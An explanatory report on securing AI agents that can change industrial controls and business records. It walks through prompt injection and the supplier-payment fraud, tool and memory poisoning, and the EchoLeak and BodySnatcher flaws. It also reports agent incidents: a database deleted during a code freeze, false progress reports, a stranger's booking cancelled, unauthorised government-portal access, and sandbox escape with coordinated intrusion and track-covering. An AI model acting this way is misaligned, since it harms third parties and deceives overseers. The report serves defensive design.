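# Security by design for AI agents that can act on industrial controls and enterprise software

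## What can an AI agent change in a business or a plant?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. While a chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier for someone to send, an agent can send the letter itself, enter the supplier's new prices in the purchasing system and close the ticket for the price change. If it is connected to industrial equipment, it can also change the speed of a motor.

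An AI agent can act on two kinds of systems. Enterprise software handles a business's finance, purchasing, customer records, IT service and cloud administration. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes and equipment, such as the pumps at a waterworks or a building's fire controls and door locks. Companies have automated both for decades with programs in which engineers specified every step in advance. An agent's model chooses the steps while it runs, based on whatever text it is given, so the harm it can do depends on what the surrounding system lets it change. Security by design means setting those limits before the system is built, by working out which parts could fail or be compromised by an attacker, what each part could then do, and what would stop it.

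Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs US executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The new term has exactly the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, and older statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026). For now, an "SI agent" in a new federal document is therefore the same software as an "AI agent" in an older one. The meanings may later differ, because the order also asks for a proposed legal definition of SI within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

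### From a sentence to a moving motor

Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based HMI*, built about as small an agent as can still run a machine. They connected language models to a Siemens PLC (programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that directly drives pumps, valves and motors) and gave them four variables to work with: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. One command goes through the system like this:

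1. The model receives text. Part of it is a standing instruction, the system prompt, which lists the machine's variables along with the network addresses and credentials of the machines. The rest is what the operator types, for example "Set temperature to 80 °C."
2. The model picks one of three tools (read, write or adjust) and fills in the details: which variable, what value. The result is a tool call, a structured request to other software.
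3. An ordinary Python function takes the request and opens a connection to the PLC over OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, with whatever credentials the PLC demands.
4. The PLC accepts the connection and changes the value.
5. The function returns the outcome, which joins the conversation so far. The model reads the whole thing again and either answers the operator or makes another call.

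The first two steps cannot move anything, because the model only produces text. The motor speeds up because ordinary code turned that text into a command and the PLC, which never receives the model's reasons, accepted the connection the command came over.

An agent in an office goes through the same loop, but its input may be an email or a database row, its tool a function in the finance system, and its credential a login or a secret key. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the cyber security agencies of five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, lists an agent's privileges separately from its tools. If an agent has a tool called "update purchase order" but a credential that only permits reading, every call to the tool fails. Least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the rights its task needs, therefore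 has to apply to the credential as well as to the list of tools. It also matters where the credential is stored. Hofmann's team put it in the text that the model reads, which is convenient on a test bench, but in production anyone who got the model to repeat its instructions would also get the credential.

To test how often models fill in the request correctly, Hofmann and colleagues gave five models the same 50 commands and counted a command as correct only if every variable ended up right. Three GPT-5 models got 48 or 49 of the 50 right, and two open-weight models (models that a company can download and run itself) got 45 each. Nine of the sixteen errors were sign errors. When told to reduce the motor speed by 10, for example, GPT-5 raised it by 10 because it left the minus sign out of the tool call. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may well make fewer sign errors, but a real plant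 has far more variables than the four in this test.

### An invented water company

Suppose a mid-sized town's water company has an AI agent in its maintenance office. The agent reads supplier emails, work orders from field crews and the plant's stored sensor readings. It edits purchasing and maintenance records. It can also request a new setpoint for a pump. A setpoint is the target value that a controller tries to hold, in this case the pressure in a water main.

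Suppose a supplier emails that a bearing will arrive two weeks late. An AI agent identifies the pump that needs the bearing and finds rising vibration in its sensor history. The agent updates the delivery date in the purchase order, schedules the next inspection earlier and requests a slightly lower pressure to reduce strain on the pump until the part arrives. A good maintenance planner might make the same changes. Because the same model handles an outsider's email and a command to the pump, an attacker could try to influence that command through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent reads.

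How much of this the agent can do without a person depends on its authority, which comes in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See data and change nothing | Search the sensor history |
| Recommend | Propose a change that a person then makes under their own login | Suggest an earlier inspection |
| Write after approval | Prepare a change that takes effect once a person confirms it | Request a new pressure setpoint |
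| Write alone | Make the change at once | Move a delivery date in a purchase order |

The levels apply to individual actions, so one agent can operate at all four at the same time. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency allows for a mix of levels in its description of an agentic workflow, where some actions run to completion and others wait in a queue for approval.

An agent that can only "recommend" needs no write credential, but "write after approval" requires one somewhere behind the approval button. A bug or a bad setting in the approval step could therefore turn "write after approval" into "write alone" without anybody having chosen it. The "recommend" and "write after approval" modes can look nearly identical to an operator, who sees a suggestion and says yes in both cases.

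Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale that sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five roles and traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Such scales measure how much the user still does, but not what the agent has permission to do. An agent whose user directs its every move may still hold a credential that would let it delete the customer database.

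### What there is to change

In enterprise software, a changed record, such as a delivery date, causes harm when people or programs act on it. A changed configuration, such as a firewall rule or the permissions on a shared folder, alters how a system behaves for everyone who uses it. A payment sends money out of the company, and recovering it depends on the cooperation of the bank and the recipient. Cloud administration has the widest reach, because an administrator's account that can start a server can often also delete it, delete its backups and change who can log in.

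ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent much like the water company's. To avoid friction, its owner gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contract files, and checks those permissions only on the day it goes live. Anyone who gains control of one of its tools can then alter contracts and approve payments. In another hypothetical scenario, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. When someone asks it to clean up the firewall logs as well, it deletes them. In both scenarios, the job needed only a small part of the access that the agent's credential allowed.

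For a plant, engineers use the Purdue model, which arranges a site's devices and networks in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the office at the top. December 2025 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and ASD's ACSC lists which AI appears at each level. The right-hand column of the table below adds the water company.

| Level | Equipment | AI in use or in prospect | At the water company |
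|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | None of its own; a source of data for predictive models | Pressure sensors, pumps |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads | The PLC at each pump |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition, the software through which operators watch and command a plant) and operator screens | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble | The control room |
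| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians, which store years of readings, and production management systems | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators | The sensor history |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and agents | Email, purchasing, work orders |

Most of the AI on the lower levels is unlike an agent. For example, a predictive model that detects failing bearings by sound returns a number or raises an alarm. Language models typically run on levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported upwards. The water company's agent also runs there, and the upward flow is enough for it to read sensor history. But a setpoint request has to travel down to a PLC on level 1, and once the company has opened a path for it, anyone who takes over the agent can use that path too.

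### Why a plant is the harder case

A wrong number in a purchase order costs money, but in a controller it can burst a main or injure someone nearby. Engineers treat protection against such outcomes as a separate discipline called functional safety. The international standard IEC 61508 uses this term for the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable equipment operating correctly. IT security does not guarantee functional safety, because a command from the right person, with the right password, over an encrypted connection can still start a pump against a closed valve.

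The two settings also differ in timing. A PLC typically runs through its control program many times a second, while a language model takes seconds to answer, and longer if it calls tools or the link to a cloud provider is slow. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) presents a prototype controller that depended on a commercial cloud model, and names that dependence as a barrier wherever delay matters. It proposes that agents start as advisers to the supervisory system and receive direct control later, if at all. A model's delay does not prevent an agent from changing the pressure target once an hour, because the PLC does the fast work of holding the pressure at that target.

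Offices replace their laptops every few years, but a waterworks may keep a controller for twenty years or longer because replacing it means stopping the process and testing everything again. Many of these devices use protocols designed before anyone expected untrusted users on the network. Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common, carries an address, a function code and data, and its basic form has no field for a password or a signature. A device that receives a well-formed Modbus write therefore carries it out, whoever sent it. OPC UA can authenticate the sender if the plant has switched that feature on. Because an agent's tool call may need no credential at the controller, designers may have to enforce least privilege at a higher level of the system.

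Finally, the effects of a change tend to be harder to reverse in a plant than in an office. An administrator can often restore a deleted record from a backup. An operator can restore a setpoint just as fast, but that does not repair a damaged pipe or recover water already sent to the town. Some office actions, such as paying a forged invoice, are also hard to reverse.

### How much write access agents have today

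The best-documented case of an agent with live write access to a plant comes from the Korea Institute of Energy Research. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints on a working air-drying plant like those that serve industrial dry rooms. The plant has commercial equipment controlled by a PLC, and several research groups use it daily. The agents' task was to bring the dew point or the temperature into a target band. In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint within a fixed range, such as a supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C, and a layer of ordinary code checked every command and could refuse it.

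The agents succeeded in 12 of 14 runs. They sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25: 15 targeted a setpoint that was off limits, nine exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. The refusal rate overstates how much the agents misbehaved, because Joo and Kim told them the goal but left them to find the permitted setpoint by being refused. The agents' false reports are harder to excuse. In at least four runs, they described setpoint changes that had never happened. In one of these, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while it reported five changes, four of them with readings to confirm them. The study covers only one plant and 14 runs, and the researchers built the safety layer they were testing, but it is still much better evidence than a product announcement.

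*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026), from a Fraunhofer team in Lemgo, Germany, describes an assistant that can make a deeper kind of change, to the program inside the PLC. The assistant gives advice, writes control code when asked, has the code compiled when the engineer triggers it, and loads it onto the PLC once the engineer confirms, so it is a clear case of writing after approval. The plant is a demonstration machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The evidence so far is a sample conversation, with a quantitative evaluation still to come. The paper says that a commercial Siemens copilot also goes from chat to deployment, but it cites Siemens' own product page for this and notes that such commercial copilots lack controlled evaluation data.

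Vendors are the only source for many other claims about what agents can change. In BizTech Magazine's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Russ Ford, a president at Honeywell, says "An AI copilot advises; an AI agent acts", and lists logbook updates, shift handovers and routine startups and shutdowns as jobs agents could take on. He would automate a low-risk logbook entry but might require a person's explicit authorisation to change a critical process. The article names no plant where an agent does any of this and gives no results.

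The most visible project on the business side, America.gov, has yet to use its write access. The US government's new portal for federal services went online on September 29, 2026, with models from Google and xAI, and answers questions in plain language. MeriTalk reported that passport renewal and Medicare enrolment are to follow later in the year. Users would then be able to start changes to government records in a conversation with a language model.

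Nobody seems to have counted how many plants use AI agents. The agencies behind the five-country guidance write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, but give no figures. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece that also offers no data, says most plants have not formally deployed agents in OT. It adds that an engineer may still install one on a work laptop to tidy files or summarise logs. The agent runs inside the engineer's logged-in session, so if the laptop can open the SCADA screens and change a setting there, the agent may be able to do so too.

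## How does the right to act become a way in for attackers?

To change a company record, an attacker normally has to get a login with permission to do so. An agent already has such a login, and it acts on the text it reads. If some of that text comes from outside the company, an attacker may be able to change the record just by writing to the agent.

Suppose a thief wants the water company's next payment to a pump supplier to land in the thief's own bank account. The attack would go roughly like this:

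1. The thief sends the maintenance office an email that looks like a notice from the supplier. Most of it is about a late bearing, but one paragraph addresses whatever software is reading and asks for a change to the supplier's bank details.
2. The agent opens the email as part of its normal work. The text joins the model's context, which is everything the model receives when it chooses its next step.
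3. The model treats the paragraph as part of its job and produces a tool call to update the supplier's record.
4. Ordinary code passes the call to the purchasing system with the agent's credential. That credential may edit supplier records, so the change goes through.
5. The log shows that the maintenance agent updated a supplier's bank details at 9:14 on a Tuesday.

Every entry in that log is accurate. The purchasing system recorded no failed login or unknown user because there were none. An investigator would need the text in the model's context at 9:14 to tell this change from a routine one, and an ordinary transaction log does not contain that text. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that audit logs of this kind "appear legitimate" and delay detection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heard a similar concern at a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants.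 ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss both prompt injection and an agent's unauthorised actions.

An agent could also change the wrong bank details by mistake and leave the same log entry. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US guidance for AI developers from NIST, NSA and CISA, separates the two cases by where the instruction came from. It uses the term "SI control incident" only for significant actions that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed, which excludes a change prompted by the thief's email.

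### Why the model follows the email

Steps 2 and 3 are an indirect prompt injection, because the thief reaches the model through material the model reads rather than by typing to it directly.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers reliably fixed by sending the database a command with empty slots. The database treats whatever a customer types into a slot as a value, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such slots and receives everything as one long sequence of text. Markers can show which part came from the company and which from an email, and developers train models to give the company's part more weight, but this makes the model more likely to follow the company's instructions without guaranteeing that it will. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to agents, calls the failure to keep instructions separate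 from other text "instruction boundary collapse". It lists this as the main mechanism behind both indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its restrictions.

The agent cannot ignore every request in an email either. A supplier who writes "please note the new delivery date" is asking for a change that the water company wants the agent to make. The thief's paragraph differs in who sent it and what it would change, and the model has to judge both from the text.

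### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler also collected statistics on how they used the programming language. To save these statistics, the compiler had Tymshare's permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file.

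Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. This makes it a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone without them can trick into using them.

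The obvious fixes were inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected that file but no other sensitive ones. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He came to favour capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it.

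The water company's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The thief can't access supplier records, but the agent can, and the purchasing system checks only the agent's rights. The agent is also more exposed than the compiler, which took a file name from a fixed place in the customer's input and used it for one purpose. An agent can treat any sentence in any document it reads as a request. Capabilities would also help less here, because an agent that holds a planner's permissions for a legitimate job can still misuse them because of instructions in an email.

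An attacker can trick an agent with an openly visible request, without hidden text. In the patching scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to clean up the firewall logs. This works because the system checks what the agent may delete but not what the person asking may delete.

### Ways in besides the inbox

An agent also reads text that its tools supply. The model chooses a tool based on a description that the tool's publisher wrote, and ASD's ACSC and its partners note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Security researchers call hostile text in a tool's description or metadata "tool poisoning". The tool's output also enters the model's context and can contain further instructions. Third-party tools carry the more familiar risk of malicious code as well, in which case the attacker may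 not need to influence the model.

Ox Security, a software security vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and code that runs on installation or import in 16%. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. These are percentages of flagged components, not of all components. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of the flagged skills. Ox also reported that 67% of servers ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure, where a customer cannot verify which code is running.

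Attackers can use an agent's stored memory to delay an attack. Many agents save notes between sessions. If an agent saves a line from a hostile email, such as "this supplier's changes need no second check", it may retrieve that line weeks later as part of its own records, with nothing to mark it as an outsider's words. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes the manipulation of memory and context among ten core risks for agents.

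Agents also read text from other agents, which designers often treat as trusted. In the purchasing scenario from the five-country guidance, other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output, so whoever controls that agent can influence them too. Xu and colleagues rate defences centred on the model as well established, but work on interactions between agents as largely exploratory.

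Some attacks bypass the model by using a stolen key or token. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about secret keys and tokens that never change, that several agents share or that the organisation protects poorly. Someone who steals such a key can call the purchasing system directly, and the agent's instructions and training will not stop them. If four agents share the key, the log cannot show which agent the key came from.

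Some systems check permissions only once, when the agent starts, and then reuse the answer. In another of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer-support agent includes a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. When an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on the stored "allow", so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. Because nothing separates the company's agents from one another, the attacker can also reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at each call would at least give the company a chance to refuse.

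NIST is developing a common vocabulary for these attacks. On November 9, 2026, it announced a draft of SP 2400-102 (NIST, 2026), a taxonomy of attacks on AI that focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The draft succeeds a March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which already covered indirect prompt injection. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until December 18, so its terminology may still change.

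Two of those headings, life-cycle stage and attacker capabilities, are enough to sort the ways attackers can get into the water company's agent. The rows below are not NIST's own categories.

| Way in | What the attacker must control | When the attacker acts | Does it depend on deceiving the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, documents, web pages | Any text that the agent will read | While the agent is in use | Yes |
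| Tool descriptions and results | Text from a tool's publisher, or data the tool returns | Before installation or in a later update; for results, at any call | Yes |
| Tool code | The program behind the tool | Before installation or in a later update | No |
| Stored memory | One item that the agent saves | Possibly weeks before the harmful action | Yes |
| Messages from other agents | Another agent, or something it reads | While both agents are in use | Yes |
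| Stolen or shared credentials | The key or token | Until the company replaces it | No |
| Permission check only at start-up | A component that has already passed the check | After start-up | No |

Training and filters can make a model harder to deceive, but they do nothing about the three rows that end in "No".

### EchoLeak and BodySnatcher

Researchers have found both kinds of weakness in products that large companies use. EchoLeak, which depended on deceiving the model, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An attacker only had to send one email, and the recipient did not have to click anything. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, the instructions in it could make Copilot send out other data from its context.

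Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of a pattern already seen in a dozen products. In this pattern, injected text makes the system put private data into a web address, and the data reach the attacker's server when something opens that address. Microsoft had defences against this, but the attack got past both its classifier for injected instructions and its removal of suspicious links (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*).

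Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May and Aim Labs published its report on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The attack let an outsider read data but not change records. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that customers did not have to do anything and that Microsoft knew of no exploitation in the wild.

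BodySnatcher is closer to the water company's problem because the agents could make changes. It was a flaw in ServiceNow, a cloud platform on which companies run IT support and other workflows. The security company AppOmni found that an attacker with no credentials could impersonate an employee in ServiceNow's Virtual Agent interface by giving that employee's email address. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reported that the attacker could then trigger AI agents as that employee, even if the employee was an administrator. eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* explained that the attacker gained all of the employee's permissions, which could include changing configurations and reaching other connected systems.

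The flaw was in how the platform identified users, so an attacker could pose as an employee and have the agents carry out requests without deceiving a model. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists it under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that predates AI agents. A better-trained model would have made little difference, but giving the agents narrower rights would have limited what the attacker could do.

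AppOmni reported the flaw in October 2025, and ServiceNow scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. EchoLeak also scored 9.3, so a buyer cannot tell from the score alone whether an attacker could read or write. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on January 12, 2026, and lists as affected the Now Assist AI Agents application up to versions 5.1.17 and 5.2.18 and the Virtual Agent API before version 3.15.2. GCVE gives 4.0.4 as the first safe version on the API's newer branch. ServiceNow urged customers who had not yet updated to do so promptly.

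### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers found both flaws and reported them privately, and the vendors had fixes before either became public. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle, meaning that it worked on a product in use. Neither they nor Microsoft reported a victim. CISA listed exploitation of BodySnatcher as "none" in an assessment two days after publication. Other evidence comes from controlled tests, such as those in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the NIST centre that evaluates AI models.

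The hostile components that Ox Security flagged are closer to real attacks, because somebody published them where companies' agents could pick them up. But Ox counted the components available, not how many agents used them or what damage followed. Ox, AppOmni and Aim also have a commercial interest in the subject.

These cases show that the attacks work on real products, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals use them. The lack of reported victims is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the log accurately records a successful attack's actions under a trusted name, and ordinary monitoring may miss the injection. A company could have recorded such an attack as a clerical error.

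### Counting the paths at the water company

A designer can count the ways the attacks could succeed without knowing how common they are. Suppose the water company's agent reads four sources that outsiders can influence: supplier emails, the documents attached to them, work orders that contractors help to fill in, and manufacturers' web pages. It has six write tools, which change a delivery date, reschedule an inspection, raise a purchase order, edit a supplier's record, close a work order and request a pump setpoint. Text from any source can lead to a call to any tool, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 paths from a source to an action.

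The agent can be split into a reading agent, which sees all four sources but has no write tools, and a writing agent, which has the write tools but sees none of the sources. The reading agent can hand over only two kinds of form, neither of which allows free text. One holds an order number and a new delivery date, and the other holds a pump number and a new inspection date. Ordinary code checks that the order or pump exists and that the date is plausible. It then starts the writing agent with an empty context and only the tool that matches the form. The writing agent uses the other four tools only when a logged-in employee asks for them.

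All four sources can still affect two tools, which leaves 4 × 2 = 8 paths. The company can also run a separate reading agent for each source, so that the code knows where each form came from. If the code accepts delivery dates only from emails and attachments, and inspection dates only from work orders, three paths remain.

| Write tool | Sources that reach it: one agent | Split in two | Split, with a reader for each source |
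|---|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery date | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reschedule an inspection | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Raise a purchase order | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit a supplier's record | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Close a work order | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Request a pump setpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total paths** | **24** | **8** | **3** |

The thief's email can no longer reach the bank details, but the agents are somewhat less convenient to use. When a supplier reports a late bearing, they can still update the order and bring the inspection forward, but they now lower the pump pressure only when a planner asks.

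The count weights all paths equally, although a wrong setpoint can do far more harm than a wrong delivery date. In this design, the split happens to remove the worst paths. Another design could also cut the number of paths from 24 to 8 but still leave the setpoint reachable.

Attackers can also send false information through the remaining paths. A forged email that reports a twelve-week delay still produces a valid form, and the company may put off a repair because of it. The handover stops an outsider from choosing the action, but it cannot verify that the supplier wrote the email.

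The count leaves out several other ways in. An attacker with a stolen key for the writing agent can reach all six tools without going through any source, and a flaw like BodySnatcher would allow the same. A poisoned tool description could mislead the writing agent directly. Employees can also undo the separation without noticing. If a planner pastes a supplier's email into a chat with the writing agent to save typing, that email has a path to every tool open in the chat.

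Finally, the count of paths covers changes to records and equipment but not leaks. EchoLeak would have worked even if Copilot had had no write tools, and therefore no paths. Willison argues that a leak is a danger whenever one system combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The water company's reading agent is exposed to hostile text, and it can send data out by opening web pages, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. If it can also see contract prices, it meets all three conditions. The company could keep the prices away from it, or use ordinary code to restrict it to a fixed list of manufacturers' pages.

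## What has gone wrong without an attacker?

Splitting the water company's agent in two stops an outsider's email from determining what it changes, but the writing agent can still do harm while doing an ordinary job for an employee. It may misread an instruction, for example by requesting a lower pressure when a planner asks "Could we run the main at a lower pressure tonight?" and only wants an answer. When told to reduce the number of overdue work orders, it may take a shortcut and close them even though nobody has done the repairs. Harm can also come from a faulty configuration around the agent. If an engineer sets up a test copy with the credential for the live purchasing system, its practice orders go to real suppliers.

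Since July 2025, agents have caused real incidents in all three ways, often with more than one cause at work.

### A production database at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software for its users, deleted the production database holding SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin's live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent was to change nothing.

The agent was doing development work, but it could also write to the production database. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the platform enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which the agent can recommend changes but not make them. Tom's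 Hardware reported that Masad also promised a code freeze that would work.

Lemkin got his data back, although the agent had told him a rollback was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

When he asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what happened, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. Nobody outside Replit can tell whether the model misread the freeze or bypassed it as a shortcut, but the configuration fault is clear in either case.

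### A stranger's place on a waiting list

On August 10, 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. According to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), OpenClaw's creator had said of the program and its security six months earlier, "It's simply not done yet".

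The agent first found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked about moving up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, then reported that the booking system did not check whether users were cancelling their own reservations. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes a message in which the agent described the cancellation as a test.

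Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. The other customer would have to rejoin at the back of the list. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says that Andrew took first place, but removing one person ahead of him should only have moved him from fourth to third. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had never agreed to deal with an agent and who, as far as the published account shows, was never told what had happened.

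Andrew's account did not give him the right to cancel other people's places. The website showed members limits that the underlying system did not enforce, and the agent worked with that system. Checking that the person cancelling a reservation also owned it would have stopped both the agent and any dishonest member.

The cause depends on what Andrew said, and the accounts differ. In Schneier's version, Andrew asked whether it was possible to move to the top, so the agent took a question as an order. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, which would make the cancellation a shortcut. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), treats the cancellation as a shortcut and calls it "specification gaming", meaning that the agent technically achieves the objective but in a way that conflicts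 with what the user meant.

### A research question and the Medicare portal

AI developers train and test models on large numbers of tasks, and in 2026 some agents doing those tasks reached systems that belonged to other people. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. OpenAI did not plan to release the model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

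Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, without an account or password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). There it ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it has found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

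At the Victorian Department of Health, agents queried a reporting system with an access key that they had found exposed. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which also covers three other public bodies. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the system's information the department meant to be accessible. An agent that finds a working key can use it, but cannot infer from this that the owner would agree.

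Two barriers were missing in the Medicare case. The portal ran commands for a visitor it could not identify, and nothing on OpenAI's side restricted the model to published data. Services Australia could delete the files and replace the credentials, but it could not undo the disclosure of what the model had already read.

### A hacking test and Hugging Face

The largest case began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI left off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

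OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those tasks. Agents that were stuck on them got out to the internet through a shared service for installing software packages, which they also used to exchange messages. Some then looked for answers on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to The Jerusalem Post, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, counted more than 700 agents that took part and found that the agents had done "extensive research" on covering their tracks.

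Most of these agents already had the right answer to their task. Some had read ExploitGym's published paper and code, and agents warned one another that the grader might also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the intrusion did not improve any scores.

In its reasoning text, one agent questioned whether running code on Hugging Face's systems was within its task. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents declined to take part, but the others continued.

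Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it. That exposure is harder to undo than the theft of Hugging Face's credentials, which the company could replace.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 4, agent traffic caused an outage of the package service. The security team rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not know that agents had been using it as a message board, and the tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

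OpenAI normally monitors much of its agents' reasoning text, but it did not run those monitors on this test. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in an ExploitGym test. Both results probably overstate the benefit of these safeguards, because OpenAI produced them itself after the event and had improved the monitor by studying this incident. Still, they suggest that a business using the public product faces a much lower rate of such behaviour than this test produced.

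### Real targets in a practice exercise

Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, meant to keep its hacking exercises off the internet, but a configuration error left the connection open. In one exercise, the target's invented name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website as if it were part of the exercise, according to an OpenAI post that Willison (2026) quotes.

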